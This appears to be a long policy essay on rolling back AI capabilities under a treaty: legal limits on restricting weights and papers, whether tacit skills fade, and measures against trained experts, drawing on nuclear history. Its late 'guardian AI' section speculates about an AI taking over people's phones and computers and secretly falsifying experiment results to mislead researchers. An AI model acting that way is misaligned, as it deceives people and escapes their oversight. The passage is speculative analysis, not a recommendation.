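The main case is *Bernstein*, which concerned encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued in 1995. A district court agreed with him that source code was speech. An appeals panel also agreed in 1999, but it limited its reasoning to code that people read and excluded the version that only machines use. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The ruling is influential, but because it was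 withdrawn, it doesn't bind other courts.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. People don't use the weights, which are trillions of numbers, to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise regards weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

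Legal writers disagree about whether language models are speech. One essay in Lawfare argues that they have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression, though it accepts that governments may regulate AI. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs often aren't messages from any person. For example, a chatbot may name a favourite Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at the company shares that opinion. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections in case the weights turn out to be speech.

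A licensing system could probably survive in court. Mark and Scher say that if the First Amendment applies, the system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

Papers have much stronger protection. An order that forbids someone to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts presume is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1971, when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Based on that case, Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that an AI paper would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test, but everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and in 2025 Mark and Scher could point to no comparable demonstration for AI. The hacking incidents of summer 2026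 would give a government more evidence, though a break-in at a company does far less harm than a nuclear explosion.

The test is even harder to meet for a paper that has been public for years, because the government would have to explain why continued access would cause immediate damage when past access had not. In 1977 the Supreme Court threw out an order that stopped newspapers from naming a boy accused of murder, because reporters had already learned his name at an open hearing.

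A treaty can't override the First Amendment, so the United States couldn't avoid these problems by signing one. A treaty could still cover countries with weaker speech protections, and a guardian AI might ignore American court rulings.

### Stopping new papers and withdrawing old ones

A ban on publishing new AI methods would be controversial but would have plenty of precedents. Besides Restricted Data, the United States has kept thousands of patent applications secret under a 1951 law. Companies also keep their own secrets. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it, and how the company put together the training data.

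Governments can often get what they want without a formal ban. thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* describes how the White House told Anthropic in 2026 not to give more companies access to its Mythos model. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear whether the government had the legal power to require this. Such informal pressure works best on a few large companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. It would work less well on thousands of academics, and it is open to abuse because no court reviews it.

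Keeping new methods secret would not stop others from discovering them independently, as Hansen did with his bomb design. It could still delay a rival, possibly for a long time if the discovery required experiments on a large cluster that nobody else was allowed to use.

Withdrawing old work has succeeded mainly in small cases. In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, the US government asked several hundred libraries to destroy a compact disc with data about public water supplies. The government knew which libraries had the disc because it had sent it to them.

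The US government had less success withdrawing historical documents. Starting in 1999, intelligence agencies removed thousands of records from the open shelves of the US National Archives and classified them again. In 2006 the historian Matthew Aid noticed that some documents he had copied years earlier were missing. The State Department had already published other withdrawn documents in its own history books. Anyone could now compare these older copies with what remained on the shelves to see which information the agencies considered sensitive.

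## Would the skills die out if nobody used them?

Some of the skills would probably die out, but only over decades, and people with enough chips could relearn most of them within a few years. Unlike weights and papers, skills last only while people can still use or teach them, so a long ban on training large models might reduce them without a rollback.

The skills that could disappear from disuse are mostly tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from other practitioners and can't fully write down. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, for instance. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a computer program, survives in libraries and on hard drives whether or not anyone uses it.

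### The case for "uninventing" the bomb

Two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, though many people say they can't be. In their view, if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the tacit part of the knowledge would die with them. Later builders would still have the documents, but they would have to reinvent much of the bomb instead of copying it. In a longer version of the argument, in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that this might happen after about two generations without any design or production.

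Building the atomic bomb took much more than understanding the physics. The founders of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos already understood the principle of the bomb, and their first plan, in 1942, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it, and they relied on judgement for the rest. A new designer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a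 classified textbook and found he couldn't.

Even a short break seems to have affected this judgement. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the younger ones came to trust their calculations more. A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their warheads.

Countries that received another country's bomb design still had to do much of the work again. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took five years, even though it could call on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years.

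These delays are weaker evidence than they seem. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States also all seem to have worked, including those of France and China, which had little or no contact with experienced designers. The designers' testimony may also be biased, because many of them opposed a test ban and had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. But the few who favoured a ban didn't deny that these skills mattered.

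### How much would lost skills delay a builder?

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to expect too much from uninvention. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which would save them from giving up or trying every approach at once. They could learn related skills from civilian nuclear power and other industries. They might also settle for a crude weapon that needs less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

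They therefore compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. This need would slow a country that tried to rearm, perhaps enough for inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice before the country finished.

Dennis similarly concludes in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article for the CIA's journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop countries from building their first bomb, but they will fail more often at the start, spend more and take longer. He adds that manufacturers gradually build some skills into equipment. In the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

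Buying machines isn't always enough, however. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted for its nuclear programme and collected the published research, but by 1991, after roughly fifteen years, it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a lack of skilled staff, although Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

Other gaps in skill set a project back much less. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, because technicians had assembled them with bare hands and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, after losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

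### Fogbank

The United States has lost and recovered at least one nuclear skill. From 1975 to 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. By then almost all the experts had retired or left, and they had kept few records of how they made it.

Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the material had defects. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity found in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning methods were removing it. Production resumed in 2008. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported a cost overrun of $69 million and a delay to the warheads of at least a year.

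Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because a rich country with a working nuclear industry forgot how to make it within about a decade. But the country recovered the skill within another decade, for much less than the price of a new submarine. Fogbank is also an imperfect example of tacit knowledge, because the original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. Keeping them in their jobs might have preserved the process only as long as their suppliers kept sending the same impure ingredient.

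The United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but its laboratories have kept hiring people, running experiments and maintaining the warheads, so this is weak evidence of what idleness does to bomb designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected Britain's Trident warhead to be its last for at least a generation, and in 2020, roughly a generation later, Britain announced a replacement. So the skills have survived well enough for a government to rely on them, though only a nuclear test could show whether that reliance is justified.

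### Taking apart more than the skills

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that skills are only one part of what a country would have to give up. A nuclear arsenal depends on materials, skilled people, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are worth having. Maintaining this combination takes constant money and effort, and if the effort stops, it starts to break down and becomes harder to rebuild.

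Ritchie doesn't think any of this could make disarmament permanent. A country determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably manage it. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, where the aim is to make rearming slower and more expensive. A country that kept its nuclear power stations would find it easier to rearm than one that closed them.

This is discouraging for a treaty that bans only the training of large AI models. Companies would still run existing models for millions of customers, so they would keep their data centres, their engineers and a strong commercial interest in better AI. In Ritchie's terms, most of the system would remain in place.

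His point about beliefs may be the hardest to apply to AI. An essay from Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that societies abandon most technologies without forgetting them, as they did with steam cars and the penny-farthing bicycle. People gave those up because they found something better or decided the old thing wasn't worth the trouble. A superintelligence that worked as its builders hoped would be extremely useful, so people would have to give it up because of the danger while still wanting its benefits.

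### Is AI research like bomb design?

Edward Raff reproduced far more machine-learning papers when the authors answered his questions, which suggests that researchers have valuable knowledge that rivals can't download. The salaries of top AI researchers are weaker evidence of this. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, but Meta may have been paying for talent or for secrets short enough to write on a page, and neither is a craft that takes years to pass on.

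Large training runs also seem to take considerable hands-on skill. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When training became unstable, they had to decide which earlier version to return to and which settings to change. Someone who had done this before would presumably have made better guesses.

Meta then published the engineers' logbook, so anyone can read what went wrong and what they tried. Developers have also shared software that saves a model's progress and restarts training after a failure. This resembles what happened with PCR. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of V3 while training it.

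AI researchers can also practise far more often than bomb designers could. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests in 47 years, or about 22 a year. Karpathy's GPT-2 run took about three hours on eight H100s, so the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could repeat it

2 × (24 ÷ 3) × 365 = 5,840 times a year

A student with access to those chips could make thousands of mistakes and learn from them, all within the treaty's limits.

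Someone limited to 16 chips would learn much less about managing a large cluster. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 16 chips would be interrupted about once every four months. Some problems, such as keeping thousands of chips in sync, wouldn't come up at all. A limit on chips would therefore stop people from practising the skills they would need to break the ban on a large scale.

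### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek is the best evidence that newcomers can learn these skills quickly. The Chinese hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023, and it released R1 in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work, and that only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

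This fits Carrigan's finding that countries that built nuclear weapons relied almost entirely on their own citizens. Many of them sent some of their first scientists abroad for training and then taught the rest at home. DeepSeek seems to have needed even less help from abroad. After the Cold War, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Libya and North Korea, but the exodus never happened.

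DeepSeek did have advantages that a group starting after a long ban would lack. Liang's hedge fund already owned thousands of chips and had its own AI researchers. The company could watch what its rivals released, test their models and hire graduates from universities where the subject was thriving. Its example shows that people can learn the skills without having worked at a leading American company, but not that they could do so forty years after everyone else had stopped using them.

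### Could AI models supply the missing skills?

In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. If today's models have partly overcome that barrier, people could store skills as well as facts on a drive, and the skills would no longer fade.

Most of the direct evidence comes from biology, where governments worry about weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in weapons-relevant biology that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120B before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

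Answering questions about a skill is different from teaching it, though. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the whole core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

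The two results are compatible. A model may be able to identify why an experiment failed, but a novice still has to describe the problem accurately and do the work by hand. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it may understate how much current models can help a novice.

Biology is only indirect evidence about AI research, and it probably understates how useful the models are there. AI research happens on computers, so a model doesn't have to teach a human anything. It can write the program, run it, read the error message and try again. Agents did all the engineering for the two NeurIPS papers without relying on a person's hands-on skill.

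However, a model can pick up tacit knowledge only if that knowledge leaves some trace in its training data or the model can practise. Plenty has been published about small experiments, but much less about what the leading companies do with tens of thousands of chips. An open-weight model would therefore be more useful for teaching the student with 16 H100s than for helping a country restart frontier training. The models that companies use in their own research may be learning what hasn't been published, which would make their weights unusually dangerous to release.

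### What would fade first?

A team's ability to work together would be lost first, perhaps within months of the company closing its training department. Detailed knowledge of particular chips and software would go out of date in a few years, as it does now whenever a new generation of chips arrives. General judgement about how to train a model would last much longer. Many of today's leading researchers are in their twenties and thirties, so some could still teach others in the 2060s.

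Even then, younger people would probably still have many of the skills. Running AI for customers requires people who can manage large clusters, and permitted research would continue to produce people who can train small models. Civilian nuclear power similarly preserves skills that are useful for making bombs. A treaty body that wanted the skills to disappear would have to stop this ordinary work too, which would sacrifice much more than limiting training would.

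If all the practical skill for large training runs vanished but the papers survived, a group with enough chips could start again from those papers. The field originally took about six years to get from the first transformer to GPT-4, while DeepSeek, which had others to learn from, took less than two years to get from its founding to R1. The new group might fall somewhere between, so two generations of forgetting would give the treaty body only a few more years of breakout time. Those years would be useful mainly if inspectors were watching for large clusters.

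The group would need even less time if it still had a good model. When engineers retire, their judgement is lost, but a saved model that could do their job would work just as well forty years later, provided that somebody had a computer that could run it. Public models can't yet replace the people who run frontier training. If the treaty body let a model that capable become public, it could no longer count on the skills dying out over time.

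## What control over trained people would be needed?

For now, a treaty body could probably exert enough control by tracking where a few thousand people work and interviewing them regularly. Governments have gone further with weapons experts by paying, moving, confining and killing them, but in most cases the skills survived and the work was at best delayed. The number of people to watch will grow if dangerous systems become cheaper to train or AI models get better at helping beginners.

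### How many people are there?

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab in August 2025. Heath asked him in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* how many people in the world could plan and train a frontier model. Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 with "a giant dollar amount of compute". He thought about 500 more would be extremely valuable on a team led by people from that group, and he put the total below 1,000.

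This is one man's guess at how many people he would trust with the money, and the number who could succeed may be different. A rival also wouldn't need many of the 150. Luan says every decision in training a model affects all the others, so a project is better off with ten of the best people than a hundred average ones.

Scher and colleagues, who cite Luan in their notes to the draft agreement, also estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started by counting the names that developers list in their publications. OpenAI credits 470 people for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Adding the contributors to three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, brings the total to 2,708. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail for a count, so the estimate of 5,000 includes an allowance for them and for other companies.

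That estimate may already be too low. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Mint's *AI boom?* cites a Financial Times story that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees during the year. These totals include sales staff, lawyers and other non-technical employees. If OpenAI reached 8,000 and a third of the employees at both companies did technical work, the two would have about 4,400 technical staff, though the one-third share is only a guess.

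A wider group is the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences. Attendance is a rough guide to the number of active researchers. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) covers thirteen conferences and includes online participants. Someone who attends three of them is presumably counted three times, and many company engineers attend none.

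Scher and colleagues suggest that between a few million and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million students had taken Andrew Ng's machine-learning course. Many of the world's estimated 47 million professional software developers could also learn the basics quickly.

The draft agreement also restricts research on better AI chips. The main chip companies employ about 900,000 people, although only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers.

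If inspectors interview each person four times a year, and each interview takes one inspector a full day including preparation, an inspector who works 200 days a year can cover 50 people.

| Group | Number of people | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a frontier training run | under 150 | 3 |
| Luan's wider group | under 1,000 | 20 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | about 5,000 | 100 |
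| Conference attendees | about 70,000 | 1,400 |
| People with basic knowledge | 10 million, as an illustration | 200,000 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world's nuclear material, so 100 inspectors seems quite achievable. Even 1,400 might be possible, but 200,000 would be the size of an army. The number of false alarms would grow too. If one innocent person in a hundred gives answers that look suspicious, inspectors would have to investigate 50 innocent people among the company staff and 100,000 among those with basic knowledge.

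### Why the number is likely to grow

A frontier training run currently takes many thousands of chips, and few people have managed a cluster that large. A treaty body can therefore focus on those people and on the researchers who could find better methods.

More people would have the relevant skills if the compute needed for training keeps falling. At the usual estimate of a threefold fall each year, 16 H100s would be enough to match the illustrative training run of 10²⁷ FLOP after about seven and a half years. Using 16 chips doesn't require experience with giant clusters, so tens of thousands of conference attendees and many students would then have the skills. A freeze on research would slow the fall in compute.

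AI models could widen the group of people able to do this research, even if training stayed expensive. AI agents can already do much of the engineering, so a mathematician with a good idea and little programming experience can now test it in a small model. If later models become good at choosing what to try, basic knowledge may be enough to do the research. Eventually a project might need almost no experts, and interviews with experts would then miss most of the research.

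### Paying experts to do other work

The gentlest way to keep experts from a banned project is to offer them a different job. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. By the late 2000s it had spent more than $800 million on projects involving about 70,000 people, or roughly $11,000 per person.

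It is hard to tell how much this achieved. Carrigan wrote in 2007 that re-employment programmes in the former Soviet Union had made slow progress in fifteen years. Few scientists went to work for hostile states, but that may have had little to do with the grants, since those states mostly trained their own people. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found some evidence that the programmes helped. About a fifth would have considered working in countries such as Iran or North Korea, and those who had received Western grants were less willing.

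The money also didn't always reach the right people. In 2007 congressional auditors found that more than half of the scientists paid by a sister programme, run by the US Energy Department, had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes were using the programme to recruit young scientists. Russia's weapons laboratories kept working throughout its membership of the Moscow centre, which it left in 2015. The grants may have stopped some scientists from selling their knowledge, but they did not remove anyone's skills.

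AI experts would be far more expensive. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic's personnel costs exceed that amount per employee per month. To match this for 5,000 people, a treaty body would have to spend

5,000 × $100,000 × 12 = $6 billion a year

Keeping researchers out of banned work might not require matching the salaries AI companies pay now. Companies pay so much because they compete for people who can improve their models, and a ban on frontier training would end much of that competition. Most researchers would presumably accept an ordinary good salary over the risk of prison. But a secret project needs only a few people and could offer them almost anything. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* mentions $100 million bonuses that Meta has offered recruits, and a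 government that wanted a superintelligence badly enough could pay more.

### Moving experts to another country

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both relocated German specialists, and both built better rockets as a result. Operation Paperclip brought more than 1,600 German scientists and engineers to the United States, partly to keep them away from the Soviet Union. But in October 1946, Soviet forces moved more than 2,000 other German specialists east in a single operation. The Soviet Union sent nearly all of them home during the 1950s, after its own engineers had learned what they could from them, and it launched the first satellite in 1957. In the United States, Wernher von Braun's team built the rocket that took Americans to the moon.

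Smaller-scale recruitment did little to reduce the number of experts elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. The US government estimated that the region had at least 30,000 senior weapons scientists, so the visas could have covered at most one in forty of them.

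Neither example is encouraging for a blocking mandate. A government that gathers the best AI researchers in one place has assembled a team that could build a superintelligence, and the danger would be much the same in any country. Relocation makes more sense for informants. Under the MIRI draft, countries would offer asylum to people who report secret projects and to their families. The CIA has had a similar power since 1949, when Congress allowed it to bring in up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families.

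### Limits on sharing knowledge with foreigners

If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, American law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's home country, and the employer needs a licence. The June 2026 order to Anthropic followed the same logic.

These "deemed export" rules have delayed people more than they have stopped them. Congressional auditors found that in 2001 the Commerce Department approved 822 licence applications and rejected three. The rules also generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, which would include much of the work at universities.

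The penalties can still be severe. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on a military drone project. In 2009 a court sentenced him to four years in prison under the related rules for military technology.

Such limits can slow the spread of a skill to other countries, but the country that imposes them keeps the skill. A treaty body would care less about nationality, because two Americans could share a dangerous method as easily as an American and a foreigner could. The MIRI draft therefore forbids anyone to assist banned research, including by teaching, supervising or publishing.

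### Interviews and checks on employment

Article IX of the draft sets out how countries would check that nobody was doing the banned research. Each country would have an agency stay in touch with researchers who work on related subjects, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report banned methods discovered by accident.

The United States and China would interview people who used to do the banned research or who do closely related work. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so countries wouldn't have to trust one another's agencies. Inspectors would also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

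Employment records could help inspectors even if everyone lied in the interviews. If thirty specialists in large training runs left different jobs for the same obscure company, inspectors would have reason to investigate it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb.

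The United Nations' inspections in Iraq are a less encouraging precedent for interviews. By 7 March 2003, the inspectors had asked 38 Iraqis for a private conversation, and only ten had agreed to the inspectors' terms. Many Iraqi scientists said that the country no longer had banned weapons. They were right, but the United States didn't believe them and invaded later that month.

Interviews had also missed things that existed. In 1991 Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, buried plans and sample parts in his garden. They stayed there for twelve years, until he told the Americans about them after the invasion. Inspectors learned much more in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan and Iraq responded by handing over a large store of documents. This supports Scher and colleagues' emphasis on protecting whistleblowers.

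Informants would be more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 100 has about a 63% chance of exposure that year, while a team of five has about a 5% chance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of relying on informants. A few researchers using ordinary computers to develop an alternative to today's methods might escape notice.

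Interviews and employment checks make it riskier for people to use their skills on a banned project, though they don't remove those skills. They seem a good complement to a limit on chips, which forces a builder to assemble a project large enough for inspectors to find.

### Travel restrictions

China has gone furthest in restricting AI experts' movements. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* says that in March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips abroad.

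By May 2026, China had replaced travel advice with a requirement for some AI experts. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, based on anonymous sources, reports that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to leave the country. The authorities choose people by how important they consider them to China, not just by rank or employer. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A broader rule that took effect that month bars citizens from leaving if officials think they may threaten the country's technology security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on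 citizens and foreigners* (2026).

It is too early to say whether these restrictions work, and they may backfire. Ambitious engineers could leave China before they become important enough to go on the list, and Tom's Hardware says Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to come home. China also wants its experts to keep working on AI in China, whereas a treaty body would want them to stop building stronger AI anywhere. A travel ban doesn't help with that if a country is running a secret project itself.

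The case of Qian Xuesen shows how badly a travel ban can turn out. Qian, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance, but then stopped him from leaving for China because he knew too much. He spent five years under surveillance and partial house arrest, and wrote a textbook on control engineering in that time. In 1955 the United States let him go as part of an exchange for American prisoners. He went on to lead China's missile programme, and China launched its first satellite in 1970. The ban probably delayed his work for China by up to five years, but the accusation that preceded it may be the reason he went to work there at all.

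### Detention

In July 1945, the Allies detained ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. British intelligence hid microphones in the house to find out how close Germany had come to building an atomic bomb. For about six months, the scientists could not work for anybody else.

They could still think, however. On 6 August they learned from the radio that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg had greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. But about a week later, with no laboratory and little information beyond the news that a bomb had worked, he gave the others a lecture in which he got the main physics roughly right.

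The scientists went back to Germany in early 1946 and resumed their careers, so detention only delayed them. Germany built no bomb because the Allies controlled its nuclear research for years and West Germany later renounced nuclear weapons. In 1957, when the West German government considered arming its forces with tactical nuclear weapons, Hahn, Heisenberg and 16 colleagues publicly refused to take part in making or testing them. They still had the skills, and no enforcer could have guaranteed that they would choose not to use them.

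Detention would stop an AI expert from using their abilities only if a treaty body held the expert for life, or at least until their knowledge was out of date, which would happen very slowly under a successful freeze.

### Killing

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the country's nuclear work. Iran and most outside observers blamed Israel. From early 2010 to late 2013, Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges to about 19,000.

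Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons, was shot dead in November 2020. Five months later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, higher than it ever had before and close to the level needed for a weapon. By the time Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kg of this uranium. Israel said it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in that attack.

The killings may still have slowed the programme, especially the design of a weapon, which relied on fewer people than enrichment did. Nobody can separate this effect from those of sabotage, sanctions and air strikes. But the killings up to 2020 didn't remove Iran's ability to enrich uranium, because other people knew how to do it and could train more.

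Intimidation worked better against Egypt's rocket programme in the early 1960s, which depended on German engineers. Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threatened the engineers' families, while West Germany offered some of them jobs at home. Most had left by the middle of the decade, and the programme never produced a useful missile. But Egypt had few experts of its own who could replace them. AI has thousands of experts in several countries, so Iran in 2010 is a much closer comparison.

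### What only a guardian AI might do

A guardian AI could perhaps watch every expert all the time. This is speculation, because no guardian exists, but a rough calculation suggests that the reading would be cheap. Suppose that each of 10 million people produces 100,000 tokens of speech, messages and code a day, which is generous. That makes a trillion tokens. At the price of about $46 per 100 million tokens that the British AI Security Institute estimated for GLM-5.2 in its hacking test, it would cost

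10,000 × $46 = $460,000 a day

New text may cost several times more, because agents in such a test reread much of their own text at a discount. Even at ten times the price, the yearly bill would be around $1.7 billion, far less than it would cost to pay 200,000 human inspectors.

The difficult part of monitoring experts is getting the data. A treaty body would have to put microphones in millions of homes and persuade people to leave them there, whereas a superintelligent guardian might take over the phones and computers that people already own. It could also react within seconds. Experts would keep their knowledge, and the guardian would step in only when one of them started to use it. A very careful expert could still work out a new method in their head or on paper without the guardian noticing, but they would need a computer to test it.

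A guardian might also mislead the experts. If it controlled their computers, it could alter the results of experiments so that promising methods seemed to fail. This would keep people from learning anything new, at least until somebody checked a result on a machine the guardian couldn't reach.

Altering memories is more speculative still. In 2013 researchers at MIT gave mice a false memory of receiving a shock in a harmless box, but they had to modify the animals' brain cells and implant optical fibres. A year later, a Dutch team showed depressed patients two upsetting stories and reminded them of one just before electroconvulsive therapy. The next day the patients could barely remember that story. Erasing professional expertise would mean removing far more than one recently learned story.

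Practical skills may be especially hard to erase. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Over several days he still got better at tracing a star in a mirror, although he believed each time that it was his first attempt. If AI expertise works similarly, a guardian that erased what researchers could state might leave much of their tacit knowledge intact.

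An expert who forgot the transformer but still knew mathematics and programming might relearn the design from papers in an afternoon, so the guardian would also have to remove the papers or erase far more of the person's education. Of the measures here, only killing people or thoroughly altering their memory could remove their skills, and neither would stop others from learning them.

### Why students can't be left out

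Luan says some of the best people in the field started only three or four years ago. If he is right, a treaty body that controlled every existing expert but ignored universities could face a new group of experts before the end of the decade.

Suppose controls stopped 99% of the 5,000 technical staff from ever working in the field again. If each of the remaining 50 trained two newcomers every four years, and the newcomers did the same, the group would triple every four years and return to 5,000 after about 17 years. Good AI tutors could speed this up, and a shortage of chips to practise on would slow it down.

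Carrigan points out that the United States and Russia worried so much about Soviet nuclear scientists leaving that they paid little attention to who came to Russia to learn. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. If Iran could send its own people to study, it didn't need to hire a Russian weapons designer.

Controlling students without controlling experts would fail too, because experts can teach in private. Even if the treaty body stopped all teaching, the skills would take decades to fade as existing experts retired.

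It is also hard to decide which lessons to ban. Scher and colleagues want to keep and even encourage research on specific uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Students entering that work need to know how to train a model, and much of what they learn would apply to a larger one. A treaty body could forbid courses on frontier training and keep advanced students in touch with inspectors, as Article IX does for researchers. It would then have to add thousands of names to its list every year, most of them people who had never intended to build anything dangerous.

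## What do existing proposals do about models and knowledge already released?

The best-known plans for preventing superintelligence leave released models, published papers and trained people alone. They are meant to stop further additions, withhold the chips that could make the existing material dangerous, or both. None of these plans requires anyone to delete a downloaded model, and all of them depend on today's models not being dangerous enough to make that necessary.

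### Existing models under the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed rules. Countries that joined their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show the treaty body their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take one or two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, depending on numerical precision, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that limit by accident.

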